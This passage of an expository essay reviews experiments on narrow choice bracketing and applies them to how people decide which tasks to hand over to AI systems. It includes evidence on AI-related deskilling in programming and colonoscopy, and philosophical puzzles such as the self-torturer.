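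## How many people judge choices in isolation, and why

The tenant may accept too many handovers because she judges each one alone. Tversky and Kahneman's gambles only partly show how common that habit is. The 73% of students who chose the dominated pair can't have been weighing the two decisions together. But someone who dislikes risk enough would take the sure option both times whether she bracketed narrowly or broadly, so we can't tell from her choices which she did.

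### The gambles with real money

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with small real payments, the largest being £10. According to Ellis and Freeman, 28% of participants chose the dominated pair and 11% chose the pair that dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman had found 60% with small real payments, so the rate varies a good deal between groups.

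Paying people made little difference on its own, since 34% chose the dominated pair when the same small sums were imaginary. With imaginary sums a hundred times larger, about 60% did. Larger sums may make people like sure gains and dislike sure losses more strongly, and these preferences lead a narrow bracketer to the dominated pair, so the increase doesn't mean that people bracket more narrowly when more is at stake.

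The 28% is a minimum because it leaves out narrow bracketers whose tastes led them to choose some other pair. To estimate the full share, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to a survey of the general American population, which used imaginary money. They estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly and 11% broadly. The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone has the same attitude to risk and that each person brackets either entirely narrowly or entirely broadly. If attitudes to risk differ, some of what the model attributes to bracketing may be variation in those attitudes. Still, the estimated share of broad bracketers was no higher than 22% in any subgroup they examined, and more educated people chose dominated pairs about as often as everyone else.

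### Selling low and buying high

Other people can make money from a narrow bracketer. The decision about gains is like a choice between £2.40 and a lottery ticket with a 25% chance of paying £10. If a participant takes the money, she has in effect sold the ticket for £2.40. The decision about losses amounts to taking £10 from her and then offering her either £2.50 back or another identical ticket. If she chooses the ticket, she has in effect bought it for £2.50, so she faces the same risk as before the sale and is 10p poorer. Anyone who could keep offering her such pairs of choices could collect 10p each time.

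Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this doesn't depend on prospect theory. A person's risk premium for a gamble is how much of its average value she would give up for certainty. If adding the same fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble changes her premium by more than some amount *d*, there is a pair of choices in which narrow bracketing costs her *d*. Only someone whose premium never changes when the outcomes shift is safe from such losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that, for people who weigh outcomes by their probabilities, even a very slight tendency to bracket narrowly can produce a dominated result.

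The same thing can happen with work, where the burden of one more task often depends on how many came before. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers. They described the same choices differently to different groups. One group chose between totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for a larger sum. Another group had to do 15 sequences anyway and chose whether to do 15 more for extra pay.

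In one version, workers who saw totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, while those who saw only the extra work wanted $2.07. Across the experiment, the wording changed people's willingness to work by 13–28%. Another group had no required sequences, so the 15 on offer were their first. They asked for $2.31, which was not clearly different from $2.07. Those who saw only the extra work seem to have priced their second 15 sequences much as they would have priced their first, which is the mistake in the invented example of the two hundred handovers.

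Suppose one worker had both average prices and had agreed to do 15 sequences for $6. Her employer offers $2.10 for 15 more, and she accepts, so she now has 30 sequences for $8.10. He then offers her a choice between totals, either 30 sequences for $8.10 or 15 for $5.30. Dropping the extra 15 would cost her $2.80, less than the $2.88 she thinks avoiding them is worth, so she takes the smaller job. She ends up doing the original 15 sequences for 70 cents less than she first agreed to. The two averages come from different groups of workers, so this example only illustrates how the prices could be used.

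### Two shops and one basket

Ellis and Freeman designed choices that could identify narrow bracketers as well as rule out broad ones. In their shopping experiment, participants spent tokens on imaginary apples and oranges, and their total basket determined their pay:

pay in dollars = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

Participants had a table of the payoffs, so they didn't need to work out square roots. Some decisions had two separate budgets, which we can picture as two shops. In one of these, a participant had 30 tokens for the first shop, where apples and oranges cost 3 tokens each, and 24 tokens for the second, where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2.

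Someone who considers each shop separately buys 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first, then 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second. She ends up with 9 apples and 11 oranges, worth $15.96. But an apple costs as much as one orange in the first shop and as much as one and a half in the second, so it makes sense to buy all the apples in the first. A broad bracketer buys 10 apples there and 12 oranges in the second shop. She gets one more of each fruit for the same number of tokens, and earns $17.56.

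The payment formula determined what participants should want. In two other experiments, people divided tokens between two risky assets or between two strangers. The researchers couldn't know what these participants wanted, so they tested for consistency instead. They gave each participant the same budget several times, sometimes alone and sometimes next to another budget. A narrow bracketer should divide the repeated budget the same way every time, whatever her preferences, because she ignores the budget next to it. A broad bracketer should never choose a combination of divisions if another available combination would give a better total on both counts, such as by paying more whatever the outcome.

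In one comparison with the risky assets, 54 of 99 people divided the repeated budget the same way each time, and another 22 changed their split by one token. Only 8 of the 99 came within one token of passing the test for broad bracketing in both two-budget decisions.

Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found 40–43% of participants consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% consistent with broad bracketing. These tests are strict, and many people failed both, so they also asked which model described each person best. The partial-narrow model has an adjustable weight, so it can fit many more patterns of choice, including random ones. If one small slip is allowed, it fits about 200,000 of the 63 million possible patterns in the asset experiment, while the narrow model fits 87. After correcting for this advantage, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad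 bracketing 13%, and intermediate models 6%.

| Best description | Risky assets | Sharing between strangers | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| Broad | 2% | 10% | 27% |
| Partial-narrow | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| None of these | 13% | 9% | 1% |

The narrow bracketers weren't careless. With a single shop, they lost an average of 3 cents compared with the best possible basket, about the same as the broad bracketers. With two shops, they lost $1.41 in one decision and $1.67 in the other, while the broad bracketers lost 29 and 11 cents.

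Broad bracketers can look strange to anyone who sees only some of their choices. In one of the sharing decisions, all of them gave one stranger $14 and the other $2 from the first budget, then gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12 from the other budget, so that each received $14. Someone who saw only the first budget would have thought them unfair. A person's use of AI could be misread just as easily. If she lets a chatbot write every report at work, she may be neglecting her writing, or she may be keeping in practice by writing letters at home.

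### People in between

Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, found many more people between the two extremes. They asked participants how much they would pay for gambles such as a 50% chance of €10. In some rounds, the gamble would exactly offset a risk the participant already faced. For example, she might stand to lose €10 in just those cases where the gamble paid €10, so buying it would fully insure her.

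A cautious person who considers both risks should pay less for the gamble alone than when it insures against an existing risk. A fully narrow bracketer ignores the existing risk and offers the same price in both cases. In the experiment, people who paid more for the gambles as investments also paid more for them as insurance, which suggests that many treated insurance as another gamble. When Zheng and Zhou estimated how narrowly each person bracketed, they found clusters at both extremes and a substantial share in the middle.

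In Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment, no participant's choices were best described by a weight on the narrow view between 0.25 and 0.71. Zheng and Zhou's result comes from a different task and method. They could measure degrees of narrow bracketing more finely because each person priced twelve gambles, but their estimates depend on prospect theory correctly describing how people value risk. Ellis and Freeman assumed much less about preferences, and their correction penalizes intermediate models because those models can fit many different patterns of choice.

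The share of people in between could matter a great deal for handovers. In the invented example, it was best to stop at about a hundred, and a fully narrow bracketer never stops. If she gives the narrow and broad views equal weight, using Ellis and Freeman's formula, she stops at about 199, by which point her losses have cancelled all her gains. If she gives the broad view three-quarters of the weight, she stops at about 133 and still saves more than three and a half of the roughly four hours possible. A little attention to the total would not help her much, but she could get most of the benefit without taking a fully broad view.

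### Why people don't combine their choices

People bracket narrowly even when combining their choices is easy, so limited mental capacity can't be the whole explanation. In Fallucchi and Kaufmann's study, workers only had to notice that 15 + 15 = 30 and add two small sums of money, yet the wording still changed their choices. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that the workers can't have been sensibly saving mental effort. Limited capacity could still matter for someone with two hundred handovers to keep track of.

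People can have the information and still bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman ran an online version of the asset experiment in which about half the participants had to click between two tabs to see both budgets. Of these 102 people, 28 looked at both tabs before making their final choices in both two-budget decisions, and 21 of those 28 (75%) were still narrow bracketers, compared with 82% of the others. In an online shopping version with a calculator, 16 of 46 people worked out the pay for at least one basket that they could get only by combining the shops. Nine of the 16 were still narrow bracketers, and only three were broad. Inattention may explain narrow bracketing by others, since 33 of the 102 people with tabs settled their answers in both decisions before they had seen both budgets.

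It is also unclear how cognitive ability relates to narrow bracketing. Zheng and Zhou report that Koch and Nafziger tested in 2019 whether narrow bracketing comes from cognitive limits or from attempts at self-control, and found more consistent support for self-control. In Zheng and Zhou's own data, the relation between cognitive ability and narrow bracketing changed direction depending on whether they estimated the degree of bracketing for each person or as a group average.

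Another explanation is that people accept a problem as it is presented. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed the four possible combinations of gambles instead of two separate decisions, nobody in the laboratory and only 6% of survey participants chose the dominated one. People who seem unable to combine choices themselves have little trouble when the combinations are listed for them. In another of the survey's problems, however, 29% still chose a dominated combination when they could see it, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't understand why.

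Showing the parts of a decision side by side reduces narrow bracketing much less than adding them up does. Ellis and Freeman showed some of their 200 online participants both budgets side by side, and told some to examine both before choosing. Neither change had a clear effect, and only two of the 200 were broad bracketers. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The instruction made people more likely to look at both tabs, but those who looked rarely combined what they saw.

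The format explains when people bracket narrowly better than it explains why. Fallucchi and Kaufmann point out that a person can consider a choice broadly however it is worded. There must be another reason why she doesn't add up the outcomes herself. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may not know how to bracket broadly, may not realise that it could earn them noticeably more, or may prefer to keep the decision simple. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

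People also sort choices into categories of their own. Someone with separate budgets for groceries and holidays may never compare a restaurant meal with a train ticket, whatever order the choices come in. Ellis and Freeman cite evidence that people tend to spend earmarked money on its intended purpose, even when they could move it. Such categories don't easily explain the shopping results, because apples from the two shops were the same, and someone who sorted her purchases by type of fruit would have grouped them together. If she had treated each shop as a category, she would again have been following the way the choices were presented. With AI, people might keep work and home apart and never notice that a chatbot drafts their writing in both, though none of these experiments tests that.

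Finally, people may bracket narrowly on purpose. The student with a daily writing target does this to avoid postponing her work, and Koch and Nafziger's finding suggests that such motives are real. The decoding task is harder to explain by motive, because the totals were identical and only the wording differed. The tenant could have a less admirable motive. If she suspects she relies on her chatbot too much, she can avoid thinking about it by considering only today's request. This would also be motivated bracketing, but researchers have not yet shown that it happens with AI.

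These causes probably operate together. In Ellis and Freeman's online experiments, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers seemed to consider only one part at a time. A similar share gave some thought to both parts but still chose as if they hadn't.

### From one page to a year of handovers

None of these figures is an estimate of how people use AI. The share of broad bracketers ranged from 2% to 27% across three laboratory experiments with similar budgets and participants, so there is little reason to expect 13% among people deciding which tasks to give a chatbot.

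AI users probably find it harder to bracket broadly than these participants did, because their decisions to delegate are spread over months. Ellis and Freeman note that there are more ways to go wrong when choices come in sequence. Someone might remember her past choices but ignore future ones, or plan ahead but forget the past. For example, the tenant could remember every task her chatbot has done for her and still treat today's request as the last one.

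However, AI users also have time to learn. Ellis and Freeman found that participants in the shopping experiment made slightly fewer errors, by the broad bracketer's standard, in their second decision with two shops than in their first. A year of using a chatbot gives a person far more practice than two shopping decisions, but she may learn little from it if she never finds out what she lost by delegating.

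*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults were each given ten grammar problems, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, or 7,200 problems in all. For each problem, participants either answered it themselves or let an AI system answer for them. The system was simulated and gave the right answer to 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the system was to get the next one right.

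Participants carried their opinion of the system from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher on a 100-point scale at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They delegated more when they believed the system was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability.

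Biswas and colleagues count any expectation carried from one task to another as an error, which seems too strict. A person who knows little about a system can reasonably take its performance on grammar as weak evidence of how it will do on travel. But whether or not they were wrong to do so, these participants clearly carried expectations between tasks rather than treating each one as their first contact with the system.

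Someone can use everything she has learned about an AI system to judge how well it will do the next task and still bracket narrowly, because the system's accuracy is only one factor in the choice to delegate. She may ignore how delegating this task adds to the effects of delegating others. To bracket broadly, she would have to consider those effects together, for example whether letting the system check her grammar and write her letters would leave her with too little practice at writing.

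In the experiment, delegating one problem didn't make the next one harder. It also didn't change what participants could learn, because they saw the system's answer either way. Narrow and broad bracketers would therefore have behaved alike. A researcher could tell them apart with Ellis and Freeman's method, by offering people the same chance to delegate twice, once alone and once alongside other chances to delegate that make it less worthwhile. People who accept it equally often in both cases would be judging it in isolation.

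Good answers lead the tenant to ask again, and if her trust carries over, this loop could also spread from one kind of task to another. If the chatbot does well with the letter to her landlord, she will probably expect more of it when she needs a dentist, and so be more willing to let it choose one.

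## When handovers affect one another, and when separate judgement loses nothing

Judging handovers one at a time can lead to worse choices only when the value of one depends on the others. If the tenant has a chatbot identify a houseplant and later lets it pick a film, neither handover changes the value of the other, so she would probably make the same decisions if she considered them together.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove exactly when bracketing makes no difference. Let *X* and *Y* be what a person gets from two choices, and let *U* be the value she puts on an outcome, measured in money. Narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices from every possible set of options if, and only if,

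*U*(*X* + *Y*) = *U*(*X*) + *U*(*Y*)

for every *X* and *Y*. Economists call such preferences additive. An example is a worker who will always do one more task for a dollar or more, and never for less. The number of tasks she has already accepted has no effect on her next decision, so she loses nothing by ignoring it.

This condition is hard to meet when both choices involve the same thing, because the fortieth task must then be exactly as tiresome as the first. It is easier to meet when they involve different things. If one choice is about work and pay and the other about food and pay, the work can get more tiresome as it goes on, as long as work and food don't affect each other and each dollar is worth the same to her. Ellis and Freeman similarly note that economists can safely get bracketing wrong when choices are neither complements, which make each other more valuable, nor substitutes,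 which make each other less valuable.

Practice can also make later tasks easier. Fallucchi and Kaufmann gave their workers a new code for every sequence so that the workers would tire faster than they improved. Otherwise, the second 15 sequences might have been less of a burden than the first 15.

### Ten tasks and four cost curves

Suppose someone has ten tasks she could give to AI. Each handover is worth 3 to her, and making *n* of them loses her *C*(*n*) = *n*²/2 in total. The numbers are invented.

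| Handovers | Total benefit | Total cost | Net result | Cost added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 24.5 | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 9.5 |

A narrow bracketer compares a benefit of 3 with a loss of 0.5 each time, so she accepts all ten handovers and ends up at −20, which is worse than never using AI. A broad bracketer compares the net results of different numbers of handovers and stops at three, for a gain of 4.5.

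She can also do this well by taking the tasks one by one, as long as she considers how much each handover would add to her costs, given the ones she has already made. After *n* handovers, the next adds *n* + 0.5, so she accepts the third, which adds 2.5, and refuses the fourth, which adds 3.5. The narrow bracketer's mistake here is to judge each task in isolation, not to decide in sequence.

As with the two hundred handovers, partial-narrow bracketing may not be enough. If she gives a weight of 0.6 to the isolated view and 0.4 to the combined one, the cost she perceives for the next handover is

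0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (*n* + 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.4*n*.

After six handovers this is 2.9, so she makes a seventh. After seven it is 3.3, so she stops, with a net loss of 3.5. She has avoided most of the narrow bracketer's loss but would still have done better handing over nothing.

These results depend on how fast the costs rise. If *C*(*n*) = 0.5*n*, every handover adds 0.5, the preferences are additive, and accepting all ten is right, for a gain of 25. If *C*(*n*) = *n*²/10, each handover adds more than the one before, but the tenth still adds only 1.9, so accepting all ten is again right, for a gain of 20. The narrow bracketer is right by luck in this second case, because she hasn't noticed that each handover adds more cost than the last. Interdependence hurts her only if the cost added by one more handover exceeds its benefit before she runs out of tasks.

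Costs can also fall. If learning to use an AI system costs 8 and every handover after the first is free, the narrow bracketer compares a gain of 3 with a cost of 8 each time and refuses all ten handovers, although accepting them would leave her 22 ahead. Checking the true added cost at each step wouldn't help, because the first handover costs more than it brings in on its own, so she has to look ahead to the other nine. Narrow bracketing can therefore lead people to delegate too little as well as too much.

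The same would happen if handovers made one another more valuable. An assistant that manages a calendar is probably more useful if it can also read the emails in which people arrange meetings, but evidence on the size of such gains is hard to find.

### Risks that go wrong together

The ten tasks had known costs, but when results are uncertain, choices can also affect each other by going wrong at the same time. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, analyse a person who sorts her sources of income, such as salary, rent and investments, into groups. For each group, she works out the guaranteed amount she would value as much as its uncertain total, then adds up these amounts. She brackets narrowly if each source has its own group, and broadly if all the sources are in one group.

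Ke and Zhang prove that a decision-maker can be sure of never choosing a dominated combination only if she puts everything in a single group. For example, two investments might depend on the same coin toss. One gains £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so together they always come to zero. But if she dislikes risk, she might consider each one by itself as bad as losing £1, and so count the pair as a loss of £2. She would then pay £1 to get rid of both, although the pair carries no risk.

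Independent risks can be an exception. She loses nothing by grouping them in any way if her dislike of a given risk doesn't depend on how well off she is or which group the risk is in. Tversky and Kahneman's two gambles were independent, but the students treated gains and losses too differently for the exception to apply.

Larger groups help even if they don't include everything. The person in Ke and Zhang's model avoids dominated choices among sources that she puts in the same group, but can still make them across groups. Merging two groups therefore makes her choices more consistent. By analogy, someone who considers all her work handovers together, and all her home handovers separately as another group, would avoid some mistakes but could still miss a risk common to both groups.

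The theorem is about income, but risks in AI use can also be correlated. Suppose the baker has one AI system keep his accounts and another check them. The bookkeeper makes a mistake in one entry in a hundred, and the checker misses one mistake in a hundred. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, one entry in ten thousand stays wrong. If the systems have the same blind spots, it could be as many as one in a hundred. The baker can't tell which is the case by looking at each system's error rate separately.

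### What AI use does to skill

Which of these cost curves describes AI use probably depends on what the person stands to lose. When people hand over access to accounts, the handovers often affect one another because of how accounts work. For example, an agent may be able to empty a bank account only because it can also read the email with the confirmation code. Someone who examines ten accounts separately examines none of the 45 pairs they form. The effect of handovers on skill is harder to work out from first principles, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

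Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The developers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The chatbot didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30% of their time writing it questions.

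How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns, with average scores from 24% to 86%. Developers who left all the coding to the chatbot finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Only 26 people had the chatbot, so these groups were tiny. Developers also chose their own way of working, so those who worked to understand the code might have done well anyway.

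*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws a similar distinction from far more data. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. AI may have replaced practice for the first group and added to it for the second, though the correlation can't establish that. Two programmers could hand over the same number of tasks and produce the same work, yet the effect on their skill could be very different.

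In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't. Still, the pattern fits the concern that small, easy handovers weaken a skill that people later need.

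All of these people were learning, but doctors who have had a skill for decades may lose some of it too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

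Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Other things may have changed at the clinics over the same winter. The later patients were slightly younger, for instance, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

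Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was close to the rate before AI.

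Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors gave up AI altogether, while the Polish ones alternated between days with and without it. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when nothing marked the screen. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study, too weak to establish how large or lasting the loss is. The review also describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors may therefore find more growths with AI even if they become somewhat worse at finding them without it.

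That complicates the curve, because a lost skill matters only when someone needs it. Suppose each handover makes a person slightly worse at every task she keeps. If she starts with ten tasks and hands over *n*, her total loss is proportional to *n* × (10 − *n*). The loss is largest at five handovers and falls to zero at ten, when she has no tasks left. But someone who hands over everything may still have to check the results, or take the tasks back if the AI system fails. Shen and Tamkin's developers fell furthest behind in finding faults, the skill they would need for checking.

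None of this evidence shows whether the loss grows at a steady rate or an increasing one. Most of it compares people with AI to people without it, or the same people before and after, and two points are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better data are scarce. Records of everyday AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

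Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to hand over none, a third, two-thirds or all of a set of tasks, and then testing them unaided. Equal losses at each step would suggest a straight line, while growing losses would suggest something closer to *n*²/2. Until someone does this for ordinary AI use, the −20 in the invented example describes what could happen to a narrow bracketer, and we don't know how often it does.

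### When no single step makes a difference

In the example of the ten tasks, the fourth handover loses more than it gains, so anyone who knows the losses knows where to stop. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case that seems to have no such stopping point.

*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses a version of the puzzle in which a woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Each time she turns the dial up one setting, she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so it seems foolish to refuse the money. But the highest settings are unbearable, and once there she would gladly return all the money to be free of pain.

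The self-torturer understands what the steps add up to. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post, describes a dial with 1,001 settings, which she can compare once a week. If she were choosing one setting from the whole dial, she would never pick the last. But she prefers each setting to the one before it, so following her preferences one step at a time takes her there.

One reply is that each step does add some pain. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that she tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of trials and the next one up on 96%. The difference would be evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, even if she can't feel it on any one occasion. At some point the added pain should outweigh another $100,000, and she should stop there. She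 would then be much like the person with ten tasks, who has to count a drawback that is easy to overlook.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now, in which case a statistical difference between settings is irrelevant. They also describe a smoker for whom the reply doesn't work. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Standard theory then tells the smoker to accept every cigarette or none, because each offers the same trade-off. Yet a person who smokes a few and then quits, to avoid putting her life at too much risk, seems rational.

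This matters for the claim that separate judgement sometimes loses nothing. The smoker's risks build up in almost a straight line at first, like *C*(*n*) = 0.5*n*, where accepting everything was right. But additivity has to hold for what a person values as well as for how the harm accumulates. Suppose each permission someone grants an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing her medical records. She might accept that risk for one small convenience but refuse seven hundred such conveniences because together they carry a roughly even chance of exposure. On the standard view, her two answers are hard to reconcile. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, both answers can be reasonable, and she has a reason to look at the total even when no permission makes the next one more dangerous.

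They propose that any solution to the puzzle should require the self-torturer to stop before the last setting, yet allow her to accept any single step offered on its own. Their example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows no further offers will follow. Surely he may accept, even if someone in the same pain partway up Quinn's dial ought to stop.

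They also imagine a self-torturer who forgets each step and doesn't expect another. He ends up in agony too, but we would hardly call him irrational. A person who uses AI without any record of past handovers is a little like him, but the tenant has less of an excuse because he can scroll back through a year of conversations.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that many sensible aims are vague, meaning that no particular moment completes or ruins them. A writer can skip any one hour of work and still finish her book, though she can't skip them all. Keeping up one's writing by not leaving it all to a chatbot looks like such an aim.

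Other philosophers doubt that the puzzle needs such an answer. According to the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, and something similar is true of other supposedly vague projects. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case for revising standard theory fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. He says it can't succeed if such projects are just instances of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each step up the dial may satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but denies that she ought therefore to take every step.

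The tenant is better placed than the self-torturer, because she can usually take tasks back. She could also write a letter unaided every few months and compare it with an old one, since a year's change may be obvious even when a week's is not. If the comparison worries her, she will know that leaving every letter to the chatbot is too much. She still won't know whether to allow herself twenty a month or twenty-one, and whichever limit she picks, one more letter will look harmless when she reaches that limit.

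## Which ways of presenting choices make people consider the whole

In 2024, Wong and Feldman ran the broadest test of how presentation affects bracketing. They recruited 896 Americans online and repeated seven of the studies that Read and colleagues had reviewed. Their paper is a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data. Six of the seven studies produced the expected pattern.

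The differences between the studies matter more than that score, because each study changed a different aspect of how the choices were presented. One of the six successful studies changed only the size of the stakes and found that people were more willing to gamble for small sums than for large ones.

### Adding up the gambles

One study used Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, in which the popular pair (A and D) is $10 worse than another pair (B and C) whether the person wins or loses. Participants saw them in one of three forms:

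- Separate: one choice between A and B, and another between C and D.
- Joined: a single choice between "A combined with D" and "B combined with C", with the amounts and odds of each part still listed separately.
- Added up: the same single choice, but with each pair described by its combined outcomes, such as a 25% chance to gain $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

| Presentation | A and D (worse) | B and C (better) | Another pair |
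|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 61% | 3% | 35% |
| Joined | 64% | 36% | not offered |
| Added up | 7% | 93% | not offered |

Wong and Feldman leave out the people who chose another pair. Among the rest, 5% chose the better pair when the gambles were separate, 36% when they were joined and 93% when they were added up.

Joining the gambles may have helped even less than that. About as many people chose the worse pair when the gambles were joined as when they were separate. Joining them also removed the other two pairs, which about a third of people would otherwise have chosen. If most of those people switched to B and C because it was the closest remaining option to what they wanted, the figures would look like this even if nobody had considered the total.

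Adding up the gambles made the answer obvious because one pair was better in every case. *Is broad bracketing always better?* (Webb and Shu, 2017) tested combined outcomes in choices that still involved a tradeoff. One choice was between $3 for certain and 120 plays of a gamble with an even chance of winning 25 cents or losing 15 cents. The 120 plays pay $6 on average, with about a 91% chance of winning more than $3 and about a 1 in 400 chance of losing money overall, but few people could work that out in their heads.

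In the first experiment, 144 people saw some gambles described in words and others as a chart showing the probability of each possible total. They accepted favourable gambles 34% of the time from the description and 72% of the time from the chart. Other gambles had an average loss larger than the certain loss offered as the alternative. For these, the chart reduced acceptance from 42% to 8% when a play could win or lose, and from 43% to 11% when every play lost money.

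A chart of totals also makes it obvious that there are many plays, which alone might have changed people's choices. Webb and Shu tested this in a second experiment with 291 people. One group read the description and also saw each play drawn as a block of ten dots, with black dots for the chance of winning and red dots for the chance of losing. For the gamble above, they saw 120 blocks.

| Share accepting the gamble | Favourable on average | Unfavourable on average | Can only lose |
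|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 63.0% | 41.7% | 36.5% |
| Words and a picture of every play | 53.0% | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| Chart of combined totals | 77.5% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

The picture made no clear difference for any kind of gamble. People could see all 120 plays without knowing what they added up to.

People who saw charts rated the number of plays as less important to their decision than the others did. Webb and Shu suspect that many participants in the first experiment never realised that the words and the charts described the same gambles. If so, people who saw the chart quickly judged a total rather than thinking about a series of choices. This works well as long as the total is accurate and complete.

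### Combined odds that change choices but not results

A much larger experiment shows that combined outcomes don't always help. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people to imagine being a supplier who can promote a product to one of two customers. In one problem, a promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. About half the participants also saw the combined odds for each option:

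| Promotion to | No sales | One sale | Two sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 84.5% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Customer B | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Seeing the combined odds changed people's choices, but the two groups made about the same number of sales, probably because the best option was easy to find without the combined odds. The average number of sales is the sum of the two customers' chances of buying, so the promotion that raises a chance by more always sells more on average. Here that is the promotion to B, which adds five percentage points instead of one. People favoured the larger increase about equally often whether or not they saw the combined odds.

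On average, the groups differed clearly only when the two promotions would raise the customers' chances of buying by the same amount, as in 857 of the 1,873 problems. In these problems, people strongly favoured the customer who was already more likely to buy if they hadn't seen the combined odds, and less strongly if they had. Equal increases bring equal sales on average, so this difference couldn't affect the average payoff. It did affect the risk. Promoting to the likelier customer makes the number of sales more predictable, so a cautious supplier would have done slightly better without seeing the combined odds.

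Showing people combined outcomes seems to help most when it reveals something that is hard to see in the separate choices. It revealed that one combination was $10 worse than another in Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, and that 120 plays rarely end in a loss in Webb and Shu's favourable gambles.

### Choices shown together but not added up

Putting choices on the same page is much easier than calculating their combined effect. Wong and Feldman offered people five bets, one for each of the next five days, each with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. Half decided about all five at once, and the rest decided only about the first. Of those who decided about all five, 63% took the first bet, compared with 59% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was the only one of the seven studies that failed.

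Someone who takes all five bets loses overall only if she wins fewer than two. The chance of that is 19%, compared with a 50% chance of losing a single bet. But participants had to work this out themselves, and perhaps few did.

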